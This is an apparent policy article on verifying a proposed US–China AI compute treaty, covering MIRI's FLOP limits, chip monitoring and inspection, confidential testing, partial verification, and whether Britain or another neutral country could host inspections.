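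A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the system. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. It would also limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Current AI systems could stay in use, but owners would have to move their chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have constant physical access. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

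A training run of 10²⁴ operations would take about five years on 16 chips, which shows why MIRI chose such a small number of chips. But about 18 groups of 16 chips could finish the run in 100 days if they worked together without losing speed. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is a twentieth of Epoch's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4, so it would forbid anyone from training a model on that scale again.

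The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, because otherwise better methods would gradually make the compute limit ineffective. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recognises that people could misuse such checks, and that publishing research on verification could help people cheat.

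A government with the power to monitor scientists and their computers could use it against political opponents. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the present course is worse, because it might let a handful of people control superintelligence. Their argument works only if superintelligence is close, or at least likely. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting certain restrictions on research to prevent something they consider improbable.

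Another objection is that countries would keep their chips and could leave the treaty quickly. A country with two million H100s that expelled the inspectors could, in theory, complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about two weeks. In practice, connecting so many chips would add time, but other governments would still have little time to respond. Destroying the chips would give them more warning, but would also end the useful AI services that MIRI wants to preserve.

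Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their treaty, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They argue against waiting for clearer evidence of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous and because chips will be harder to track as their number grows.

Several other drafts exist. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a specific amount of compute. Those limits differ by up to a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges that its writers are not well versed in international law.

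### Would inspectors learn too much?

An inspector who sees a company's training methods could help a competitor catch up. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides build small secure computing centres together. The inspecting country would provide and guard the machines, so it could trust the results. The host country would control everything that left the centre, perhaps releasing only a "pass" or "fail". AISI tried a related technique in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot used chip security features to test a model confidentially.

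The two governments would first have to be sure that the equipment contained no hidden transmitter or secret flaw. Designing the equipment jointly and dismantling randomly chosen units would help, but Baker and colleagues expect both to be demanding.

For now, the least intrusive methods are the least developed. A register of chip locations would reveal little about how companies build their models, and there is a precedent for sharing such information, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Giving inspectors constant access to the chips would raise much greater concern. Governments could therefore start with the register while engineers work on safer ways to see what the chips are doing.

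### Is a partial check worse than none?

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, they monitor only what countries choose to show them. An honest country might then slow down while its rival continued in secret, with both believing that inspections had proved something. That would be worse than an open race in which each country knew the other was competing.

But verification doesn't have to catch every violation, because a larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection, as in the earlier two-country example. It might be possible to impose such a penalty on a country that depended on imported chips, but it would be harder to impose one on the United States, or on China if it made its own chips.

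A higher limit is also easier to check, though it permits more powerful models. Suppose inspectors could find every site except one with 10,000 chips. That site would need almost eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷, but only 29 days to exceed 10²⁵ and three days to exceed 10²⁴. Partial verification could therefore support a high limit quite well for the next few years, but would offer little reassurance for MIRI's limit.

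A requirement for outside review, as in the American-Chinese example, would be easier to sustain than a ban because a developer that could get permission would have less reason to build a secret data centre. It would have more reason to build one if reviewers took many months, leaked information or rejected most plans.

### Could Britain host the inspections?

Shavit suggests that companies unwilling to admit foreign inspectors could send randomly chosen chips to a neutral site, after removing storage devices. Britain could offer such a site, and AISI has more experience testing frontier models than most governments. Offering one would also fit the Manchester Compact's principle of independent checks.

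China would have good reasons to refuse British inspectors. Britain is a close American ally, has joined Pax Silica and depends on American companies for access to new models. Chinese officials would have to assume that anything the inspectors learned could reach Washington. A country such as Singapore might be more acceptable, although it would need to recruit specialists both sides trusted. The United States and China could also inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did with their missiles.

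The United States and China would first need to decide who was responsible at home. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has an institution clearly in charge of assessing frontier AI. American agencies are competing for the role, while in China it is split among at least half a dozen ministries and security bodies. A neutral inspector who found a suspicious chip would not know which office could order a data centre to explain it.

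Britain could more easily help develop the tools. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes build verification skills together, and names AISI as a possible team in its cheating contest. Britain could host a version open to Chinese engineers, using small clusters of older chips and public models. Neither side would have to expose a frontier laboratory, and both could try to break the equipment before relying on it.
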